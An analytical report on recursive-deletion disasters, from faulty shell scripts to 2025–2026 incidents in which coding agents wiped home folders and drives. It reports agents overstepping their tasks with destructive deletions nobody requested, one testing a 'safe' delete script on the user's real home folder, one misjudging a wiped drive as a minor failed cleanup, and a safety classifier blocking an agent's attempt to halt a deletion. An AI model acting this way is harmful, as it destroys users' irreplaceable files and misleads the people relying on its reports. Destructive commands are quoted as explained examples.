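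In March 2015, Krishnan reported in *restarting testing build of squid results in deleting all files in hard-drive* that restarting an unreleased build of Squid deleted all the files on the hard drive. This happened every time. On one machine, the script responsible failed at the end because `rm` had already deleted `id`, a standard program the script needed. Red Hat's automated test could not record a result for the faulty build because the reporting program needed `grep`, `ps` and bash, which were also gone. Red Hat fixed the package before any customer received it. The test of the new build restarted Squid, waited half an hour and then checked that `/home`, `/etc` and other main folders still existed.

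In December 2021, Kyoto University lost about 77 terabytes of data from its supercomputer, or 34 million files from 14 research groups. Backups could not restore the files of four of those groups. The university's *Data loss in storage* (2021) had initially put the possible loss at nearly 100 terabytes.

The Stack's *HPE software update wipes 77TB from Japanese supercomputer* quotes a translated letter in which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the system, took full responsibility. A backup script used `find`, a program that searches for files and can also delete them, to remove log files more than ten days old. HPE improved the script and renamed the variable passed to `find` to make the script easier to read. It then overwrote the old version with the new one while the old one was still running.

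Bash reads a script piece by piece as it runs, so it executed the beginning of the old version and then text from the new one. The new text used a variable that the old beginning hadn't set. Because the variable was empty, `find` deleted users' files in the storage area `/LARGE0` instead of old logs. An empty variable can misdirect `find` as easily as `rm`. GNU `find`, for example, searches the working directory if the command doesn't name a folder.

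The university's dates fit this account. The deletion began at 17:32 on 14 December and went on for 43 hours. It affected files that nobody had updated since 17:32 on 3 December, exactly eleven days before it began. `find` ignores fractions of a day when it calculates a file's age, so a search for files "more than ten days" old finds those that are at least eleven days old.

The Stack describes `/LARGE0` as backup storage, but Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* indicates that it held the originals, which the system regularly copied to a second area. Previously, if a file had disappeared from the original, the next backup also deleted it from the copy, so an accidental deletion would spread to the backup. When backups resumed at the end of January 2022, the system kept such files in the copy for about a week. The university also replaced the faulty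 part of the program with a method that does not delete anything.

In both cases, someone who read the relevant code on its own could easily have approved it. Lozano's line may have worked in the package it came from, and HPE's old and new scripts may each have been correct. The error arose when a running script combined two pieces of code, and one used a variable that the other defined under a different name or not at all. In many other programming languages, the program would have stopped at the undefined variable.

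### A desktop theme that emptied a home folder

In March 2024, a Linux user known as JeansenVaars installed Gray Layout, a theme for the KDE Plasma graphical desktop, and lost the personal files in the home folder. The system then asked for an administrator's password. The user refused to give it, but the files were already gone because deleting them did not require a password.

A "global theme" for Plasma can contain programs as well as colours and icons. A message on the KDE developers' mailing list, *Meeting on store content distribution after Monday's Plasma meeting*, explains that this theme ran code through a bundled widget, a small desktop add-on. claydoh (2024), in *Do not install global themes!*, identified the widget as PlasmaConfSaver, which was not compatible with the newly released Plasma 6. People who searched the theme's source code found this line, which Hackaday's *User Beware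 The Fine Line Between Content and Code* (2024) reproduces:

```
rm -Rf "$configFolder"
```

The exact cause is still disputed. Some users blamed an empty variable, but this line, like `rm -rf "$DIR"` on Ana's disk, deletes nothing if the variable is empty. The quotation marks also stop the shell from splitting the value. If this line deleted the files, `configFolder` must have held a valid path to the wrong place.

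Missing quotation marks elsewhere could have produced such a path. In *How do I save the current KDE Plasma configuration as a theme?*, Guss77 reviewed a similar add-on, Plasma Customization Saver, and found unquoted arguments both in the script and in the command that called it. Guss77 considers this the same problem that deleted the home folder. If a program passes a script an unquoted path containing a space, the script receives only the part before the space as its first argument, and quoting that argument inside the script does not restore the rest. *Trusting content on the KDE Store* (Edmundson, 2024) describes the cause only as "a mistake in some shell parsing", which is compatible with that explanation.

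KDE removed the theme from its store. Edmundson, a KDE developer, first proposed clearer warnings, and later proposed separating data-only themes from those that contain scripts, along with audits and better sandboxes. He argued that KDE could not prevent themes from running arbitrary code without limiting what they can do. A Hackaday reader replied that a theme should only describe the desired changes, and that a well-tested installer should make them reversibly. The argument about giving agents shell access is much the same.

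### Four defences and their gaps

Shell programmers have known about these dangers for decades and have several defences. The most direct is to write `${VAR:?}` instead of `$VAR`. If the variable is unset or empty, the shell prints an error and stops the script. Valve's line would have been safe in this form:

```
rm -rf "${STEAMROOT:?}/"*
```

The shell makes this check before it starts any program, so `rm` never runs if the check fails. But the programmer has to remember to add it at every dangerous use of every variable. The check also accepts any value that is not empty, such as a single space, a slash or the path of the home folder.

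A single `set -u` line at the top protects the whole script, but only against unset variables. `STEAMROOT` was set to an empty string, so the option would not have stopped the deletion. It might have stopped Steam's script earlier, at the other variable that triggered the reset. It would also have helped in Kyoto if the old script had turned it on, because the option stays in force for the running shell even if someone replaces the script's text.

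ShellCheck is a free program that looks for mistakes in shell scripts without running them. Its warning SC2115 flags recursive `rm` commands that would target the root folder, its contents or another important location if their variables were empty. The warning recommends `${VAR:?}`, and ShellCheck's documentation uses the Steam line as its example. SC2115 covers only `rm`, so it would not have flagged a deletion with `find`, and it ignores a target that is a single variable, like the one in the KDE theme. ShellCheck also examines a script as it stands in the file, and the faulty combination in Kyoto never existed as a file that could be checked in advance.

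The last defence is `rm`'s refusal to delete the root folder, an option that GNU calls `--preserve-root` and turns on by default. As on Ana's disk, it does nothing against `/*`. The output of Red Hat's test contains no refusal to delete the root, but it does contain separate errors for `/boot` and `/home`, which `rm` could not remove because other disks or partitions were attached there.

People make the same mistake by hand. kumar (2020), in *No root permission for ( rm /\* )*, wanted to delete the files in a subfolder of the desktop, typed `rm /*` instead of `rm *`, and asked the developers of Arch Linux why the system had allowed it. The command was not recursive, but on Arch several entries in the root directory, such as `/bin`, are links to folders elsewhere, and plain `rm` deletes links. This probably explains why the computer no longer started properly.

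GNU has since added a stricter setting, `--preserve-root=all`, which also makes `rm` reject any target that is itself an attached drive. It would have protected `/home` on Red Hat's test machine, but not keyvin's backups, because the target there was `/media` and the drive was attached further down. Another option, `--one-file-system`, is off by default and makes `rm` skip other drives attached below the target. It would have saved the backups but not `/home`.

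The following table shows whether each defence would have stopped the deletion, assuming that the programmer had applied it correctly to the faulty command.

| Case | `${VAR:?}` | `set -u` | SC2115 | `--preserve-root` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTunes | No | No | No | No |
| Bumblebee | No | No | No | No |
| Steam | Yes | Not at that line | Yes | No |
| Squid | Yes | Yes, if the variable was unset | Yes | No |
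| Kyoto | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| KDE theme | Probably not | Probably not | No | No |

The only defence that requires no effort from the programmer would not have prevented any of the six losses. ShellCheck also warns about unquoted variables and commands that delete system folders, and these warnings would have flagged the iTunes and Bumblebee lines. Together, the defences could have prevented most of the losses, but only if somebody had used the right one in each case.

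### Disasters that needed no shell

The shell is only partly to blame if similar disasters also happen without one. In December 2007 the Icelandic company CCP released an update for its online game EVE Online. The installer was supposed to delete a file called `boot.ini` from the game's folder. Windows XP had a file of the same name at the top of the C drive and needed it to start the computer. The installer deleted `\boot.ini`, the Windows file, and some players' computers would no longer start.

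An installer of this type calls the operating system's delete function directly, so no shell split the path or expanded a variable. The deletion was not recursive and removed only one small file, but the damage was severe because that file was important. A structured tool such as `delete_file(path)` would have deleted the same file if given the same path, unless its code rejected paths outside the game's folder.

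Steam's uninstaller for Windows has a related problem. GamingOnLinux quotes a warning from Valve that the uninstaller deletes the whole folder in which the user installed Steam. If someone chose `C:\Program Files\` by mistake, instead of a folder named `Steam` inside it, the uninstaller removes the other programs there too. Valve tells such users to delete Steam's files by hand instead of running the uninstaller. The path is complete and the uninstaller reads it correctly, but its designers assumed that everything in the folder would belong to Steam.

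So paths and recursive deletion are dangerous even without a shell, but the shell added more danger in some of the six scripts than in others. It was essential to the iTunes and Bumblebee disasters. In Bumblebee's case, a function that takes one path as one value would have looked for `/usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`, space included, and found nothing. Kyoto's failure also depended on the shell, because bash reads a script while running it, whereas a language such as Python loads the whole program file first. The shell was probably essential to the KDE case too, if the explanation about quoting is correct.

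Steam and Squid are less clear. If Valve's programmer had written the script in Python and told it to delete everything inside `STEAMROOT + "/"`, an empty `STEAMROOT` would still have made it start at the root, because joining an empty string to a slash gives a slash in any language. A tool could have rejected the empty value, but only if it received the value before other code added the slash. The shell made the mistake easier by turning a failed command into an empty string and carrying on, but a structured tool would have needed to check where the path led to prevent the loss reliably.

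### Which bugs reach users

Apple, Valve, Red Hat and HPE all employ experienced programmers, and their mistakes span two decades in which the dangers of unquoted and empty variables were common knowledge. This suggests that skill alone does not prevent this type of error. Some of these programmers even saw the danger, including the one who wrote the "Scary!" comment and, presumably, whoever wrote the check in the iTunes installer.

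The six cases are weak evidence of how often such errors happen. A script with the same flaw won't make the news if it never runs with an empty variable or an awkward disk name, or if it deletes only a few files nobody misses. Even the download count Hackaday gives for the KDE case doesn't yield a rate. People had downloaded Gray Layout nearly 3,800 times before the accident, and Hackaday reasonably infers that most of them kept their files. But the theme was written for an older version of Plasma, and if the bug appeared only under Plasma 6, most of those installations were never at risk.

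Testing also affects which bugs become known. The Squid bug deleted everything at every restart, so Red Hat found it before release. The iTunes and Steam bugs occurred only with an unusual disk name or a failed start, conditions that a tester may never create. Ordinary testing misses such rare bugs, so the disasters that reach the public tend to come from code that worked for nearly everyone. An agent that writes a new deletion command and runs it immediately skips testing, so even errors that a first test run would have caught can reach the user's files.

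## Deletion disasters caused by agents

Between October 2025 and September 2026, users of Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor reported that agents had deleted home folders and whole disks. Many of the commands contain slips from the example of Ana's toy disk. Harnesses usually record what an agent runs, so several users could publish the exact command. In other cases, the only explanation is the one the agent gave afterwards.

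### An empty variable in Bengaluru

The Mythic Society in Bengaluru, India, documents ancient stone inscriptions, temples and coins. On 19 July 2026 Udaya Kumar P L, who directs its digital conservation project, was using Claude Code with the model Fable 5 to clear an application's cache. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* prints the command that the agent ran. The first part uses `find` to look for folders with `ache` in their names, and the second starts an inner shell for each of them:

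```
sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null" _ {}
```

`find` puts the folder's path in place of the braces. The inner shell receives it as `$1` and is supposed to delete what the folder contains. This is a sound way to pass a path, provided that the text for the inner shell stands in single quotes. The agent used double quotes, so the outer shell replaced `$1` with nothing, as with the nested shells on Ana's disk, and each inner shell received this:

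```
rm -rf ""/* 2>/dev/null
```

This amounts to `rm -rf /*`, as in Steam's script. The line also discards error messages, so `rm` printed nothing about the files it failed to delete.

The agent ran `rm` as `www-data`, a common web server account with few permissions on Linux, but the deletion still reached the Windows drives. Udaya's machine ran Linux inside Windows through WSL2, a Microsoft feature that attaches the C and D drives as the Linux folders `/mnt/c` and `/mnt/d`, so the pattern `/*` covered them. `rm` does not gain privileges as it works through a disk, although The CyberSec Guru attributes the damage to elevated privileges and "root escalations" along the way.

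WSL2's default settings offer a better explanation. They give every Linux account the same rights to files on Windows drives as the Windows user who started WSL2. With those settings, `www-data` could delete nearly everything on C and D that Udaya could, so the photographs on those drives would have been less protected from this command than the Linux system files. The CyberSec Guru also reports the loss of live databases inside Linux. The settings don't explain that loss, because database files normally belong to a separate account.

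The society lost about 15% of its records, including the only photographs of some sites. Udaya tried two recovery programs, which listed the names of the deleted files but found only zeros where the contents had been. When the operating system deletes a file on a modern solid-state drive, it usually sends the drive a signal called TRIM, and the drive then erases the freed space. The data can disappear within minutes, even if nobody writes new data to the drive.

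The deletion lasted about four minutes. According to The CyberSec Guru, the agent noticed files disappearing and tried to kill the process, then to shut down WSL2. Claude Code's safety classifier, which reviews actions before they run, blocked these attempts twice, apparently because they looked like interference with a running workload. Udaya finally stopped the deletion by shutting down WSL2 himself. The story comes from his own write-up, issue 82165 on Claude Code's public bug tracker. By early September, no person at Anthropic had replied to him.

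If his account is right, the classifier made two mistakes with the same cause. The text of the deletion command mentions only cache folders in one application, while a command that kills processes or shuts down a whole system looks drastic. A reviewer that judges commands mainly by their text would tend to allow the first and block the second.

### Home folders used as scratch space

On 10 July 2026, a day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in a Mac's home folder during a cleanup task in Codex. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that a sub-agent, launched by the main agent to review its work, "misexpanded" `$HOME` and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Shumer stopped the command before it finished.

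Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, investigated a handful of such reports. According to his explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the deletions mostly occur when Codex has full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tries to override the `HOME` variable to define a temporary folder, but makes "an honest mistake" and deletes the real home folder. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an automated summary of Sottiaux's August follow-up, likewise describes agents reusing variables such as `$HOME` in cleanup commands.

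`HOME` normally holds the path of the user's home folder, and many programs use it to decide where to put their settings. A developer who wants to test a program without touching those settings can point `HOME` at an empty folder for a while. The danger comes when it is time to delete that folder. Consider this line, which looks as if it would delete `/tmp/test`:

```
HOME=/tmp/test rm -rf "$HOME"
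```

The shell expands `"$HOME"` before it makes the assignment, so `rm` receives the real home folder. The agent can also delete the real home folder by overriding `HOME` in one command and deleting `"$HOME"` in the next, because some harnesses start a new shell for each command, which restores the old value. Sottiaux's explanation fits either case.

Both mistakes would have been harmless with an invented name such as `TESTDIR`, because the variable would have been empty and `rm -rf ""` deletes nothing. `HOME` is dangerous because it nearly always has a value, which is also why `${VAR:?}` and `set -u` would not have helped.

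The command in Shumer's case contains the full path rather than `$HOME`, perhaps because the report shows it after expansion. If the model wrote the full path itself, the shell had nothing to interpret, and `delete_folder` would have received the same wrong path.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover every complaint about GPT-5.6. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the case of the developer Bruno Lemos, who lost a production database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had asked for. The model seems to have made a bad decision about what to run, which no quoting rule would have prevented.

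The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a home folder in August. Guillemot (2026) had asked Fable to stop agents from filling the disk with temporary files by giving each agent its own part of `/tmp` that would later disappear. When Guillemot said that the resulting script felt too complicated, Fable began critically reviewing its own design. The review triggered a safety classifier twice, and Anthropic's system switched the session to an older model, Opus 5, and then to the even older Opus 4.8.

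Opus 4.8 noticed that a careless cleanup of `/tmp` could delete files elsewhere, because links inside `/tmp` can lead to them. It therefore wrote a "safe" delete script meant to work only inside `/tmp`, and tested it by trying to delete Guillemot's home folder. The script should have refused, but it deleted the folder.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer lost 700 GB, including a week of work, and attributes the loss to a "variable collision". Daily News' *Claude Downgrade Bug Deletes Developer's 700GB Home Directory* reports that the script used the same variable name for the path under test and the path to clean up afterwards. If so, the check may have correctly rejected the home folder before the cleanup step deleted whatever path the variable still held. Bash makes this mistake easy because a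 variable set inside a function is visible to the whole script unless the programmer declares it local, but programmers can make the same mistake in any language.

The choice of test target was the more basic error, because a folder created for the test would have exposed the bug without destroying anything of value. Guillemot recovered many files from GitHub and from copies elsewhere on the disk, which Codex pieced together.

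### Tildes

In December 2025 a Reddit user, LovesWorkin, asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository and lost the contents of a Mac's home folder. Willison (2025) quotes the command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The command's first three targets are folders in the repository, and the last is the home folder. The user's original post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, shows that the command comes from a log that Claude read afterwards. Claude picked out the command and explained it, but readers do not need to rely much on its explanation, because the command would certainly have deleted the home folder.

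It is less clear why the agent added `~/`. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents and has an interest in such stories, suggests that the model may have copied a pattern from its training data or assumed the cleanup included the home folder. Alternatively, the repository might have contained a folder literally named `~`. An agent that listed the folders and copied their names into a deletion command would produce exactly this line.

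The same thing had happened to another user ten days earlier. According to Docker, issue 12637 on Claude Code's bug tracker describes an agent that created a folder named `~` by mistake. When the agent later tried to remove the folder, it ran `rm -rf ~` and deleted the user's home folder, as in the example of the quoted tilde on Ana's disk.

In October 2025, Mike Wolak reported in issue 10077 that Claude Code, running in Ubuntu under WSL2, had deleted every file that belonged to the user. The command probably contained `/*` in some form, although the report is often grouped with the tilde cases. The log contains thousands of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`, which a deletion aimed at the home folder would not have touched, and `rm` refuses to delete a plain `/`. According to Docker's account, which does not give the command, Wolak had left Claude Code's permission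 prompts on. He apparently approved a command whose text did not show how the shell would interpret it.

### One Windows command on several drives

Seven reports on Cursor's forum and one on OpenAI's describe losses from a badly quoted `rmdir` on Windows. Four of them reproduce the command, and each time it has this form:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"<path>\""
```

Because of Ana's mistake with backslashes in PowerShell, one of the targets passed to `rmdir` is a lone backslash, which means the root of the current drive.

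*Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* describes a June 2026 case in which a user asked Cursor's agent to move a project folder from the desktop to the D drive. The move succeeded, and the agent then tried to delete the empty original folder with a command it labelled "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd". The command deleted about 200 GB, including much of the installed software, and the user had to reinstall Windows.

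Before reinstalling, the user copied Cursor's data folder and later recovered the command and 95 kilobytes of its output. The output consists of "access denied" messages for files all over the drive, which `rmdir` would not have produced if it had received only an empty folder. The paths in these messages start with a bare backslash, as in `\PROGRA~1\`, rather than with `C:\`, which supports the explanation that the target was the lone backslash.

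The recovered data also show that one step before running `rmdir`, the agent had deleted a file with a structured tool, `delete_file`, and Cursor had recorded the user's approval. The `rmdir` command ran without any recorded decision because the user had allowed commands to run automatically. Cursor tracks deleted files in a separate table, but that table covered only `delete_file`, so it had no record of the 200 GB.

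On 28 July a similar command emptied a D drive. According to Aleksey_Nm (2026), in *[Windows] Agent Shell*, Cursor was running Grok 4.5, and a sub-agent wanted to remove a temporary folder after converting some Excel files:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""
```

The Windows journal of file changes recorded about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The command's error output listed folders at the top of the drive, such as `\System Volume Information`. But the temporary folder still existed and `rmdir` had returned an error code, so the agent concluded that the cleanup had failed because of a minor problem with a locked folder. It didn't realize that the command had wiped the drive.

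The path has no trailing backslash, although Aleksey_Nm blames one for the deletion. The backslash before the last quotation mark is part of the agent's attempt to escape that mark. A Cursor employee confirmed that this kind of quoting can make the deletion resolve to the root of the drive, and called it a known pattern. Aleksey_Nm also blames the shell's working directory, which was the folder being deleted, but it probably mattered only because it was on D, which made D the current drive.

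The earliest of the Cursor reports, *Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor*, dates from late 2025 and shows how an agent can arrive at this command. The agent was trying to delete a folder named `[episodeId]`. PowerShell's `Remove-Item` treats square brackets as a wildcard, so its first attempt probably matched nothing, and it had also suppressed error messages. It tried escaping the brackets, then switched from `Remove-Item` to the `cmd /c` form, after which the F drive was empty. PowerShell's `-LiteralPath` option would have solved the original problem.

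The agents added inner quotation marks as a precaution, which is normally good practice. None of the three paths contains a space, so the marks were unnecessary, and without them each command would have deleted the right folder.

Codex has also produced the command. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, the target was a small test folder called `qa,comma`, but the user found the whole project folder empty afterwards. Based on the empty folder and the 14 seconds the command ran before timing out, the user suspects that `rmdir` lost its argument and deleted the contents of the working directory. Under the same rules as in the Cursor cases, the deletion would have started at the root of the E drive, and the timeout may have cut it short.

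Misplaced backslashes are dangerous in other commands too. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes one in a PowerShell script that was supposed to clear temporary Python folders but emptied a drive.

### The same path in two conventions

In August 2026 another Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup on a Windows computer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent believed it had put the backup in the wrong place and ran this command to remove it:

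```
rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"
```

The agent deleted the user's own profile folder and commented, "Sorry, typo." The user wrote that the entire drive was gone, but Windows survived, and Rocky (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users' folders!*, points out that the screenshots show only the loss of the user folder.

The agent was using a Unix-type shell on Windows that writes `C:\Users` as `/c/Users`. Both articles suggest that the unfamiliar format led the model to mistake the real profile for a temporary folder. A more specific possibility is that the agent passed the path to an ordinary Windows program, which would read `/c/Users/harih` as a path from the root of the current drive, giving `C:\c\Users\harih`. The backup would then have ended up in the wrong place, in a new folder called `c`, and deleting "the same path" from the Unix-type shell would have deleted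 the original. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain why the agent tried to remove a stray copy.

A folder name can cause similar confusion. In *Deleting all files from a disk using an agent*, a Cursor user lost 1 TB of data after an agent tried to delete a folder that appeared in Git as a row of dots. One dot and two dots have special meanings in paths, but the report does not establish how this name led to the deletion of the whole disk.

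### A correct path that led to the wrong files

In September 2026 Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a developer's project in 103 seconds, though no program had misread a command. The developer wanted to refresh the project's test copy. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the existing script could not update the copy in place, so the agent wrote a new script that would delete the old copy first.

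The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The agent's script treated the junctions as folders, followed them and deleted what it found there. It logged 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old copy.

The deletions included the project's `.git` folder, which holds its change history. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls that history unrecoverable, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the figures come from the developer, whose Reddit post has since disappeared.

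*Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, by yurukusa, lists an earlier case of this kind, in which an agent's `rm -rf` followed junctions and emptied `C:\Users`. A `delete_folder` tool would have received the correct path in both cases and could have done the same damage, depending on how its author had handled links. But its author would have had to solve that problem only once and could have tested the solution on a harmless folder, whereas Claude Code wrote its deletion script from scratch and ran it on the only copy.

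### Logs and later explanations

The causes of these losses rest on evidence of very different quality.

| Case | Intended target | What the agent deleted | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | Cache folders | Files on the C and D drives | Full command, from the user's report |
| Shumer | Probably a temporary folder | Most of a home folder | OpenAI's review of several reports |
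| Guillemot | Nothing outside `/tmp` | Home folder, 700 GB | User's account and secondary reports |
| LovesWorkin | Three project folders | Home folder | Logged command, as Claude read it |
| Issue 10077 | Unknown | All the user's own files | Logged errors, command not known |
| Cursor, C drive | One empty folder | About 200 GB | Logged command and output |
| Cursor, D drive | One temporary folder | About 210,000 files | Logged command, output and file journal |
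| Cursor, F drive | One project subfolder | The whole drive | List of commands, no output |
| Opus 5 | A misplaced backup | User's profile folder | Screenshot of the command, motive unclear |
| Junctions | Old copy of a project | 48,218 live files | Script's log and the developer's analysis |

Other reports depend almost entirely on what the agent told the user. In *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, Cursor's agent apologised for a badly quoted `cmd /c rmdir` that had emptied the desktop. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a Cursor employee identified the commands from a screenshot of the agent's post-mortem. A language model can write a fluent account of an error without having the relevant facts, so such accounts are weak evidence on their own. These two are fairly believable because they describe the same form of command as the logged cases.

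*Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data* gives incorrect quoting as the cause of the deletion. Cursor's staff called the loss in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* a familiar scenario. Some of the largest losses have no established cause. One user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* lost 700 GB after asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project, and another in the same thread lost about 240 GB after telling it to move source code to a different drive. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, described the loss of a C drive on 21 July 2026 in *CRITICAL BUG*. In each case, the agent may have misquoted a path or chosen the wrong folder.

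The shell mattered most in the best-documented cases. In Bengaluru and on the C and D drives, the agent wrote the correct path to the right folder, but a shell reinterpreted the line. A tool that took the path as a single value would have deleted the right folder. Such a tool would also have treated `~/` as an ordinary name, unless its author had added support for the abbreviation. A typed field alone would have offered little or no protection against Opus 5's command, Guillemot's script or the junctions.

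Having such a tool is not enough, however. The agent in the C drive case had just used `delete_file`, but it still turned to the shell to delete the folder.

### How agents differ from script authors

Valve could fix Steam's script for everyone by changing one file, but Cursor has no single file to correct because its agents write the faulty `rmdir` command anew each time. The command appeared under Cursor in late 2025 and again in June and July 2026, with at least two model settings, and Codex also wrote it. The models may share a tendency to escape quotation marks with backslashes. Correcting one instance doesn't prevent others, but a company can train the tendency out of a model or block the command in its harness.

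Agents also run a command as soon as they write it, usually on the user's own disk, without the kind of test that caught the Squid bug. The deletions took 40 seconds on the D drive and 103 seconds in the junction case, leaving little time for anyone to notice a problem.

Agents made many of these deletions without being asked. The C drive's owner had asked for a move, and the owner of the lost Windows profile had asked for a backup. Aleksey_Nm's sub-agent was removing its own temporary folder, and the agent in issue 12637 was removing a folder it had created by mistake. A human programmer might have harmlessly left the empty folder on the desktop until later. Agents seem to tidy up more readily, and each extra deletion is another chance to get a path wrong. When a deletion fails, they may also try again with a blunter command, as happened on the F drive.

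In some respects agents are less dangerous than faulty installers. A mistake in a published script can damage thousands of computers, whereas an agent's mistake normally affects only one. Agents' logs also make errors easier to trace. The owner of the C drive reconstructed the cause from a backup of Cursor's data within days, while nobody has fully explained what happened on keyvin's computer. Some agents also notice their mistakes. The one in Bengaluru tried to stop the deletion, and the agent on the C drive wrote in its private reasoning that a quoting problem had deleted the root directory, though only after the command had finished.

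### Protections that users had switched off

People often reply to these stories that the users had disabled the safeguards. Vaughan, who writes about Codex, found that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion occurred in full-access mode without a sandbox. The owners of the C and F drives had both turned on automatic execution, and the F drive's owner accepted part of the responsibility for that reason.

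The reply is right that a sandbox limited to the project folder would have kept most of these commands away from personal files, however badly an agent had quoted them. But Vaughan's observation does not show that the model makes fewer mistakes in a sandbox, because a user has no disaster to report when the sandbox blocks an agent's attempt to delete a home folder.

OpenAI did not rely on this defence. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that Sottiaux considers the behaviour undesirable even when a user has deliberately switched the protections off. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the company called the deletions extremely rare and said they should not happen at all. Full access gives the agent permission to delete a home folder, but the users had never asked it to.

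Some users also had less choice than the reply suggests. Cursor's staff told Aleksey_Nm that terminal commands had no sandbox on Windows, and Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work there without WSL2. These users could have set up a virtual machine, but the usual alternative to automatic execution was a prompt for every command, which Cursor's staff recommended after the C drive report. A participant in the thread objected that people who are prompted for every harmless command soon approve commands by reflex, and the Cursor employee agreed.

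Two of the losses happened with some protection in place. Wolak had left the permission prompts on, and in Bengaluru a classifier was active but allowed the deletion. In both cases the dangerous target apparently emerged only when the shell expanded the line. A careful user reading `"rm -rf \"$1\"/*"` in the middle of that long `find` command would have needed to know which of two shells would replace `$1`, and the model that wrote the command had got this wrong.

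## Disasters that passed through structured interfaces

Typed fields alone do not prevent amplification. In five incidents between 2017 and 2026, a single wrong or missing value did serious damage, although there is no sign that a shell split a path or replaced a variable. Four of them went through named actions with defined options or fields. Amazon has not published what kind of interface its engineer used in the fifth, so that case is weaker evidence. In each case, it matters whether the value was of the wrong type or merely wrong, whether a narrower type would have rejected it, and what limited the damage.

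### Blanks with a meaning

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, ran part of its systems in a private cloud, a block of computing capacity that Google reserves for one customer. In early 2023, Google's operators set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one parameter blank. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the system then defaulted to a fixed one-year term, which nobody knew at the time it would do. In May 2024, after the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud. UniSuper got no warning, because Google sent warnings only before deletions that a customer had requested.

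In a joint statement with UniSuper (2024), Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, attributed the loss to an unprecedented sequence of events. But the mechanism was much like an empty variable in the shell, because the tool accepted a missing value and gave it a meaning the operators had not intended. A field with a required choice between a fixed term and no end date would have rejected the blank.

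The operators had followed Google's procedures and could not have known about the default, so more care would not have helped much. A test after the installation would have found nothing either, because the private cloud worked normally for a year. Google retired the tool in late 2023, months before the deletion, but the term stayed in force.

The deletion affected only one of UniSuper's private clouds. The fund's backups in Google's separate storage service were in the same region but survived, and they helped the two companies restore the systems after several days of work.

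A Linux program caused a similar loss a month later. systemd is a collection of software that starts and manages most Linux systems, and one part of it, `systemd-tmpfiles`, creates and deletes files according to a set of configuration files. Despite its name, it has long handled more than temporary files. The systemd developer Luca Boccassi, writing as bluca (2024), in *tmpfiles footgun, apply directly to the forehead*, explained that the default configuration includes `/home` so that a new system can create that folder in a special form. Version 256 added an option that deletes everything the configuration files would create:

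```
systemd-tmpfiles --purge
```

If the user didn't name a configuration file, the program used all of them, including the one for `/home`. Slashdot's *Systemd 256.1 Addresses Complaint That 'systemd-tmpfiles' Could Unexpectedly Delete Your /home Directory* quotes a user who lost a good portion of a home folder this way. It also quotes Boccassi's first reply, "Maybe don't just run random commands that you know nothing about". The manual described the option correctly, but in a single sentence that did not mention `/home`. Boccassi explained, below a comment by jak90 (2024) in the same discussion, that the option was meant for uninstall scripts, which would name only the configuration file that came with the software being removed.

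The shell did not contribute to this loss, because the command contains nothing for it to expand or split. A structured tool that took a list of configuration files would have caused the same loss if it treated an empty list as "all of them".

The developers corrected the option in three steps. Rosbrook (2024) added a warning about `/home` in a patch called *man* and advised users to do a dry run first, which lists the files without deleting them. Four days later, in *tmpfiles*, Poettering (2024) made `--purge` fail unless the user names at least one configuration file. A user could still name a file that covers too much, so in version 257, systemd (2024) limited the option to configuration lines that their author has marked with a dollar sign. According to the current systemd manual, `--purge` is usually the wrong command.

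### An identifier one level too high

In April 2022 Atlassian, the company behind the project-management software Jira, wanted to remove an old app called Insight from its customers' sites. A site holds all the products a customer uses, along with the customer's users and permissions. The team that requested the deletion supplied the identifiers of the sites instead of the identifiers of the app on each site. According to Atlassian (2022), the deletion API, the interface through which other programs request deletions, accepted identifiers for both apps and sites and deleted whichever one the identifier belonged to. Within 23 minutes, a script had deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

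These values were valid identifiers of the wrong kind, so a narrower type would have prevented the disaster. The API worked roughly like the first of these two imaginary functions, and the second would have been safe:

```
delete(id)
delete_app(app_id)
```

The API evidently could tell apps from sites, so the check would have been easy to add. Without it, the person running the script never had to state which of the two to delete. The damage grew because a site contains its apps, so an identifier one level too high covers everything below it, as a shortened path does on Ana's disk.

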